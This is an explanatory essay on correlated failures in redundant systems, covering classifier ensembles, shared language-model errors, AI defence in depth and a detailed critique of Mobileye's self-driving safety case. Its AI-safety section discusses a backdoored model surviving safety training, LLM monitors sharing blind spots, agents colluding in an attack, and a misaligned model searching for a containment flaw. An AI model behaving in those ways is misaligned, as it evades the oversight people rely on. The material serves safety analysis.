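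CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures with text instead of sorting them into fixed classes. CLIP-S did better on images of man-made things and ResNet-50 did better on images of nature, and each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right. An *ensemble* combines several models' outputs, and it can use this difference by giving more weight to the more confident network. An ensemble of ResNet-50 and ALIGN-ZS classified 83.4 percent of images correctly, nearly seven percentage points more than ResNet-50 alone.

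Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge. This describes the trend fairly, but even their most different pair of networks failed together more than twice as often as independence predicts. If a system were safe whenever either network was right, adding ALIGN-ZS to ResNet-50 would cut its failure rate from 23.5 to 12.5 percent. That gain is worthwhile but smaller than the one Knight and Leveson found from combining three of their students' programs.

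### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors among language models. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
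| Average agreement when both were wrong | 42 percent | 60 percent |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13 percent | 33 percent |
| Pairs that agreed more than random answers would | 100 percent | 97.5 percent |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models agreed more even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Developers who choose the best available model for each channel may therefore end up with less diverse channels.

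Different product names are weak evidence that two models fail independently. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An engineer who used the two as diverse channels and compared their answers would almost never have detected an error on those questions.

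However, random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are nearly right and two models with nothing in common might both give them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimated from how often other models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

A system that votes can fail when many of its components choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the majority often outvoted it.

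Repeated answers from one model can look independent and still share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. Answers from copies of the same model scattered almost independently around that model's average, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average was often wrong, and different models' averages were wrong in the same direction. The errors in these averages had a correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging many answers from one model removes the scatter but leaves the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by about 5 percent.

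Kim and colleagues found that models of the same family were more alike, but this study did not clearly show that. The two findings may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs from one leaderboard and could detect much smaller effects.

A standard formula converts a correlation ρ between N models into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as

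N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. By the formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.3. The study compares 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

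### From common errors to rare ones

Many of these models fail on a tenth or a quarter of their inputs, while a safety case may concern failures on one in 100,000 inputs or far fewer. As with separately written programs, measuring the dependence between common errors does not establish the dependence between rare ones.

The 1,000 images shown to networks A and B illustrate the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models such errors by giving each network j a hidden score,

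Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is a random quantity shared by all the networks and ξ_j belongs to one network alone. Both follow the standard bell curve, and a network fails when its score is below a threshold. With ρ at about 0.61, the model reproduces the table for A and B exactly. An analyst could then lower the threshold until each network fails on one input in 100,000 and calculate how often both would fail. Other assumptions fit the same table equally well but give very different results.

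| Assumption about the rare failures | Probability that both networks fail |
|---|---|
| They are independent, although common errors are not | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The hidden-score model still holds, with the same ρ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| κ remains 0.33 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Every rare failure is shared | 10⁻⁵ |

The answers differ by a factor of 100,000, and the 1,000 images provide no evidence for choosing between them. Rare failures may have different causes from common ones. Many errors on ImageNet are confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and more training could reduce them. But a situation that nobody has recorded will still be missing from both networks' data, so the remaining failures could be more dependent than the ones that training removed.

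An average can also hide complete dependence in one kind of situation. Suppose 100 of 100,000 test images show heavy snow. Both networks fail on every snowy image, and each fails independently on 1 percent of the others. Each then has about 1,099 failures, of which they share about 110, and κ is 0.09. The second network gives no protection in heavy snow, even though this κ looks close to independence.

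Testers can easily find this problem by calculating the joint failure rate separately for each kind of weather, but they cannot calculate that rate for a situation missing from the test set.

### Safeguards for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI also rely on several layers of protection, an approach engineers call *defence in depth*. They train a model to behave safely, monitor what it does, and limit its access to files and networks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to defence in depth.

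Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent and any one is enough for safety, the probability that they all fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, ten times the single technique's. As with redundant computers, a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats all ten is enough to make them no better than the single technique.

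To see how much techniques overlap, Dung and Mai assessed seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail. They considered only techniques applied through training or design, leaving out monitoring and containment. The table gives their judgements for four:

- training on human ratings of the model's answers;
- training on ratings by another AI system;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
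- representation engineering, in which developers find and alter the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept extra cost or lower performance | Works | Works | Unclear | Works |
| Capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
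| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Works | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Works | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes the model misbehave broadly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Safe behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

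Human and AI ratings share five weaknesses, so using both adds little protection under those conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. At least one of them works in every row of the table except the last, although nobody had shown debate working in a highly capable general system. Dung and Mai also see promise in more radical designs, such as an AI that answers questions but has no goals. These designs avoid many of the shared weaknesses, but developers may reject them as too costly.

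Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is useful for spotting shared weaknesses, but its entries are judgements without probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also cite a real case of several layers failing together. Hubinger and colleagues planted a harmful behaviour, triggered by a particular phrase, in a language model, and three standard safety techniques used together did not remove it.

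Monitoring may share weaknesses with training if the monitor is itself a language model. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. A monitor could likewise approve a dangerous action if it shares the monitored model's mistaken belief that the action is harmless.

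Agents running on the same model share a common cause of failure. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and joined in the same attack. Multiplying the agents' separate probabilities of misbehaving would have put the chance of this near zero.

Containment is more plausibly independent, because engineers can build much of it from conventional parts. The absence of a network cable, for example, does not depend on training data. But a model whose safety training has failed may look for a way out, which makes a containment failure more likely. Suppose safety training fails with probability 1 in 100, and the containment has a flaw that a well-behaved model would find by accident with probability 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ that both fail. If a model that searches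 for the flaw finds it one time in ten, the probability is actually 10⁻³. Engineers should therefore use the probability that containment fails against a model that is trying to escape.

### The case for diversity

A less reliable backup can be more useful than a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of the first component. Suppose the first component fails on 10 percent of inputs. If the backup fails on only 5 percent, but always where the first component also fails, the pair fails on 5 percent. If the backup instead fails on 20 percent, independently of the first component, the pair fails on only 2 percent. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often give priority to safety techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if those techniques are less reliable.

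Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They combined a classifier that was right on 82.9 percent of images with several that were right on no more than 77.4 percent, and the ensemble was right on up to 86.7 percent. Adding a weaker classifier to a stronger one can evidently improve accuracy if the two were trained differently enough.

How engineers combine the components also matters. When the 15 models in the study of Colombian law voted, the right answer lost. But to detect danger, engineers can let any single component stop the machine, so that the system misses a danger only when every component does. False alarms limit this approach. If 15 components each raise one false alarm every 1,000 hours, at different times, the machine will stop about every 67 hours.

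Voting can work despite correlated errors when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that in open-ended reasoning, mistakes may lead to many different results while correct reasoning leads to one. The right answer can then win the most votes even if each model finds it less than half the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirming independence at very low failure rates is infeasible, but they think engineers can justify modest confidence in it and detect signs that it is missing. They recommend using diversity to support similarly modest claims. In a nuclear power station, one system controls the reactor, a second intervenes if the plant begins to leave its safe range, and a third shuts the plant down. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. The second system almost certainly reduces the frequency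 of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

The second learned system proposed for self-driving cars would also reduce how often the emergency brake has to act. Suppose the main network makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and the second system handles nine out of ten of these mistakes. The emergency brake then has to act about once every 1,000 hours. With 100 test cars driving day and night, developers could measure that rate to within about 20 percent in 40 days, without assuming that the two networks fail independently.

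## A worked case: self-driving cars

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published a safety argument for a complete self-driving car. They follow a correctness policy for planning, the software that decides how the car moves, and offer a proof that this software will never cause an accident. They follow a rareness policy for sensing and multiply the failure probabilities of redundant channels. Their employer, Mobileye, has since built products on both ideas but changed the target.

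### Where the target comes from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that the probability of a fatal accident in an hour of human driving is 10⁻⁶. They assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if they are a thousand times safer, which gives a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, someone who rides 300 hours a year would have a fatal accident once every 3.3 million years on average.

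The paper gives little support for the factor of a thousand. It cites the death rate from air bags and the standards of aviation, and it describes 10⁻⁹ as the probability that a wing will come off in flight. This misreads the aviation figure, which covers one failure condition at a time and does not apply to the strength of wings. A limit of 10⁻⁹ for all fatal accidents together is about a hundred times stricter than aviation's combined limit for system failures.

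The estimate for human drivers is also rather high. Based on the 2013 American death rate, the target is about 270 times better than human driving, not a thousand times. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites research suggesting that the public might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, and would broadly accept a hundredfold improvement. A target of 10⁻⁹ is stricter than both.

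### Why planning and sensing get different policies

Mobileye justifies the split between sensing and driving decisions by how clearly one can define an error in each. Whether there is a car ahead is a matter of fact, so developers can run the sensing software on recorded drives and count how often it misses one. Whether the self-driving car should have given way at a junction depends on what the other drivers would have done next, and two careful people may disagree about it. A recording can't resolve the disagreement, because the other drivers would have reacted to a different choice.

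Testing the planning software on real roads would be impractical at this target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take 30 billion miles, and that developers would have to start again whenever they changed a line of code. They also reject simulation, for the reason described earlier. Mobileye therefore aims for no planning failures at all.

### The rule for following distance

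The planning software follows a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which express mathematically the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead, leave enough room when it changes lanes, and give way to someone who wrongly takes its right of way. It must also allow for road users it cannot see, and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

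The first rule shows how the method works. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. The car behind needs time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car ahead;
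- ρ is the response time of the car behind;
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time;
- b is the least braking that it will then apply;
- B is the hardest braking that it expects from the car ahead.

The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead needs. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour. Suppose also that ρ is half a second and that a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 15.25 metres before it brakes and 96.1 metres while braking, and the car ahead stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 55 metres, which the cars cover in a little under two seconds.

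The proof uses induction, as the proof about the two valves did. The car starts at a safe distance, and there can be no collision while the distance stays safe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car stops. The formula makes the safe distance just long enough for this, so the car cannot hit the one ahead. If the car stops, it must not move off until the distance is safe. The same reasoning applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe, however long the car drives.

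### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than B and never reverses. If that car braked at 10 metres per second squared in the example, a car following at 55 metres and braking at the minimum rate, b, would hit it at about 38 kilometres an hour. The proof depends just as much on the following car braking at b or harder, so b has to be lower on a wet road.

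Engineers could protect the car against any braking by the vehicle ahead by setting B to infinity. The car would then treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary and keep 111 metres away, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the choice of B trades safety against usefulness, and they want regulators to set it.

The other rules need similar assumptions. For example, the car may assume that a person standing beside a residential road might start to move but will stop again within 50 centimetres. On a motorway, it may assume that the vehicle ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that vehicle swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the self-driving car may be unable to stop in time. Under the rules, the self-driving car is not responsible for the resulting crash, which does not involve the vehicle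 that swerved.

The claim that the car will not *cause* an accident is therefore much weaker than a claim that it will not have one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent other cars from hitting it. They prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules, but not all human drivers will.

Their figure of 10⁻⁶ for human drivers counts fatal accidents whoever was to blame, but for sensing they apply the 10⁻⁹ limit only to accidents for which the self-driving car would be to blame. A car could therefore meet that limit and still kill people more often than once in a billion hours.

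The proof also requires accurate measurements of the position and speed of everything around the car. In the example, if the sensors overestimated the speed of the car ahead by 10 percent, the formula would give a safe distance of 43 metres instead of 55. Planners can add a margin for small errors like this, but the formula gives no protection against a car that the sensors do not detect.

### A majority of three channels

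Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous sensing error. In a *miss*, the system treats a dangerous situation as safe. In a *ghost*, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, so the car may brake hard for no reason with another vehicle close behind.

They propose three sensing channels that use different technologies, with the car following the majority. The whole system then misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it. Let p be the highest probability of a miss in any channel, and let c be a number such that, for every pair of channels,

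P(both miss) ≤ cp².

If the channels are independent, c is 1. If c is 10, two channels may miss the same danger up to ten times as often as independence would predict. Three channels make three pairs, and the probability that at least one pair fails is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the three pairs. Therefore

P(system misses) ≤ 3cp².

The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

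If c is 1, each channel can have a p of up to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour while keeping the system's misses within 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 164,000 hours without a miss on a channel, or about 232,000 hours if misses and ghosts have to share the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require around 10⁵ hours of recorded driving instead of 10⁹. Developers can also replay the recordings whenever they update the sensing software.

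Even if the channels are independent, this budget is too large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that hardware breakdowns and software bugs could also cause accidents, but they allocate the entire 10⁻⁹ to sensing.

### Testing the assumption of independence

If 1 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that also makes a second channel miss, any pair of channels fails together at a rate of 1 percent of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Independence predicts 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so c is about 550. The system then misses dangers at between 180 times the target rate, if the shared causes affect all three channels at once, and 550 times, if they affect a different pair each time.

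c is roughly β/p, where β is the shared fraction, known as the beta factor in aircraft analysis. Making each channel ten times more reliable without changing β therefore makes c ten times larger. The system's failure rate falls only tenfold, not the hundredfold expected if the channels failed independently.

As with Butler and Finelli's two programs, testing would almost certainly not reveal the problem. A given pair has a 97 percent chance of no joint misses in 164,000 hours, and the data would then be consistent with any c up to about 55,000.

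Developers would need nine billion hours without a joint miss to show that each pair fails together no more than 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. That is three times what they would need to test the complete system against 10⁻⁹ directly, so measuring c does not reduce the testing required. They need some other reason to believe that c is small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons why two sensing channels that make different errors need not fail in the same way at the same time. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake harmless metal for an obstacle, while a camera is better at recognizing harmless metal but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it, whereas lidar may report objects that aren't there because the droplets reflect its pulses. In very thick fog, a channel that keeps detecting danger will also make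 the car slow down, so an unnecessary stop does less harm.

This is good evidence that separate sensors remove some common causes, but it does not give a value for c. It also leaves out causes in the data and software, such as gaps in training data that make networks fail together. Mobileye's own methods could introduce another common cause. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe software that labels recorded drives automatically, using a powerful lidar and later moments in the recording. If developers trained or tested every channel with those labels, all of the channels could miss an object that the labelling software overlooked.

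### How long a failure lasts

The calculation also has a problem with units. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define errors by whether a channel makes one in a given situation, but their target is a rate per hour. They describe the data they need as 10⁵ examples in one place and 10⁵ hours in another. These are the same only if each hour counts as one situation, but their planning software makes a decision every tenth of a second.

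Multiplying two hourly failure rates does not give an hourly failure rate. To find the right formula, suppose two independent channels each fail λ times per hour and each failure lasts τ hours on average. At any given moment, the probability that channel B is in a failed state is about λτ. Channel A starts to fail λ times per hour, so it does so during a failure of B at a rate of λ × λτ. B starts to fail during a failure of A equally often. The rate of joint failures is therefore

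2λ²τ per hour.

If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and each failure lasts an hour, both channels will be down at the same time once in 50 million hours. If each failure lasts only a minute, this will happen once in 3 billion hours.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) describes a car with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Each channel has a mean time between failures of 10⁴ hours, counting only failures that would prevent the car from following the RSS rules. Shashua (2020) had set the same goal for a car that drives on cameras alone. Weast, who worked for Intel and Mobileye, multiplies the two channels' failure rates directly and concludes that together they would fail once in 10⁸ hours.

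The table tests this with the formula above. The last column assumes that 1 percent of each channel's failures disable both.

| Average length of a failure | Time between joint failures, independent channels | Time between joint failures, 1 percent shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 180 billion hours | 1 million hours |
| 1 minute | 3 billion hours | 1 million hours |
| 30 minutes | 100 million hours | 990,000 hours |
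| 10 hours | 5 million hours | 840,000 hours |

Weast's figure is right if the channels are independent and failures last half an hour on average. It is far too pessimistic for a network that briefly misreads a scene. If a sensor stays out of alignment for a long day's driving, the figure is 20 times too optimistic, and the pair would miss his target of 10⁷ hours. But even a small proportion of shared failures matters much more than how long each failure lasts. If the channels share 1 percent of their failures, the pair fails about once in a million hours, whether a failure lasts a second or half an hour.

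Two of Weast's other figures are wrong. He puts the human rate of injury accidents at one in 50,000 hours, so one in 10⁸ hours would be 2,000 times better, not 10,000 times as he says. He also calculates that 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, which he says no fleet could feasibly drive. The correct distance is 300 million miles, only slightly more than Waymo had reported by June 2026.

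### Two fleets and two phones

Mobileye has tried to make the channels independent by developing them separately. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one driving only on cameras and the other only on radar and lidar. Each channel must detect everything that matters and build its own model of the surroundings. Many other developers combine the data from all their sensors into one model, which may fail if a single sensor does.

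With two channels, the car can still drive if mud covers a camera in one of them. Having each channel drive alone also tests whether it is a complete backup or only fills gaps in the other.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* states that tens of thousands of hours of data for each channel can replace hundreds of millions of hours for the combined system. The smaller figure is reasonable for showing that a single channel averages 10⁴ hours between failures, since 30,000 hours without a failure would be enough at 95 percent confidence. But data from two fleets on different roads, one for each channel, provide no evidence about how often both channels would fail in the same place at the same time.

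Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asks how likely they are to crash at the same time. A bug in one phone's software is very unlikely to crash both, but both would lose their connection if they used the same mast and it failed.

### How redundant designs combine their channels

With two channels there is no majority, so engineers must decide what the car will do when the channels disagree. If either channel can make the car brake, the car misses a danger only if both miss it, but a ghost in either one causes a false stop. Weast regards false stops as uncomfortable but harmless if drivers behind keep a safe distance. He also notes that drivers often follow too closely, which supports Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' decision to count ghosts as a danger.

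The next table compares three designs. Each channel has one miss and one ghost per 10,000 hours, and each error lasts 30 minutes.

| Design | Time between misses, independent channels | Time between misses, 1 percent shared | Time between ghosts, 1 percent shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Two channels, either can brake | 100 million hours | 990,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
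| Three channels, majority decides | 33 million hours | 970,000 hours | 970,000 hours |

If the channels are independent, the majority design has three times as many misses as the two-channel design, because three different pairs can fail. Once 1 percent of failures are shared, the difference almost disappears. The third channel then helps mainly by making false stops nearly 200 times rarer.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends a majority vote to reduce both missed objects and unnecessary emergency stops. It also describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in some conditions while the driver remains available to take over. One channel, designed for comfort as well as safety, combines data from all the sensors and normally controls the car. The system also calculates a separate safety limit from each type of sensor. If the car violates two or more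 of these limits, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

A vote works only for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake. Three channels that estimate a lane's position may give three different answers. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz therefore propose a design with a *primary*, a *guardian* and a *fallback*. The primary estimates where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's estimate.

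This design can go wrong in three ways:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it;
- the primary is wrong, the guardian correctly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too;
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

At least two components fail in each case, so the bound of 3cp² applies here too. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state the result for independent failures. A common cause of failure would weaken the result in the same way that it weakens a vote.

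They also argue against training one large network on all the sensors together. In a simple mathematical example, two sensors give signals that are easy to learn and the third gives one that is hard to learn. Each signal is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Separate networks with a majority vote soon reach an error proportional to ε². A single network quickly learns the easy signals but then takes 1/ε times as long to benefit from the hard one, which is a thousand times as long if ε is one in 1,000. The example gives a good reason to train the channels separately, but it assumes independent errors, so it is not evidence that real sensors have them.

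Car designers also use redundancy so that a car can keep driving after a failure. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares a design in which three channels vote with two designs that have a backup. In the first backup design, an ordinary channel provides full driving function and comfort, while a simpler safety channel runs beside it and takes over if it fails. Only the safety channel has to meet ASIL D, the highest integrity level in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. In the second, the backup starts only when needed.

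Mobileye uses redundancy to justify a lower reliability goal for each channel, whereas *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* requires every channel to keep its original integrity level even when there are other channels. The two positions do not directly conflict, because an integrity level governs how rigorously engineers work as well as how reliable the hardware must be. But the stricter approach depends less on the channels failing independently, because each one would still be a sound design if they all failed together.

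### A human benchmark and unreasonable risk

Mobileye's published requirements used to centre on a thousandfold improvement. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) instead requires that the time between failures be at least as good as human statistics and that the system eliminate unreasonable risk. The company must also disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

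They add the second requirement because statistics on human driving include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. A computer that matched the average would match some behaviour that nobody would accept from a careful driver. People judge drivers by whether they take care as well as by how often they crash.

The lower statistical target makes the argument for redundancy much more convincing. If the goal is to match Weast's human rate of one injury accident in 50,000 hours, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours could meet it together even if nearly a fifth of each channel's failures were shared. Developers could check this without assuming independence by running both channels on the same trips for 150,000 hours without a joint failure, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night about two months. The same kind of check for fatal accidents would take much longer because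 they are rarer.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, also reject total harm as the only test. They agree that self-driving cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but think the public could reasonably object to cars that met this condition. In one of their examples, the cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, the cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs.

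A self-driving car can also be safer than average overall even if its computer drives dangerously. Suppose the car has 10 percent fewer deaths than the average car, but only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car might be even safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the benefit of one safety feature offsets the harm done by another part of the system.

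The opposing view is that if self-driving cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they meet every other condition leads to more deaths. This argument is strong when the improvement is certain, but Koopman and Widen answer that it will not be certain in the first years, because there will be too few deaths to measure it. In that period, regulators need other evidence, such as compliance with safety standards and an absence of negligent driving.

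Each requirement also catches problems that the other would miss. RSS alone would allow a car that other drivers often hit but that was never to blame, which a comparison with human accident rates could expose. A ban on unreasonable risk could exclude a car that was safe on average but regularly ignored stop signs, which the comparison alone would allow. The effect of the ban depends heavily on who defines "unreasonable". Mobileye's 2024 requirements call for the company to disclose the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk, but a disclosed boundary can still be wrong. The value chosen for B in the distance formula, for instance, determines which rear-end collisions count as the other driver's fault.

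Neither requirement deals fully with faults that affect many cars at once. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad software update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone could respond. Suppose an update reaches 10,000 cars and raises their rate of fatal crashes to 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the company withdraws it after each car has driven ten hours, the expected number of fatal crashes is ten. At the original target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number would reach ten only after the fleet had driven ten billion hours.
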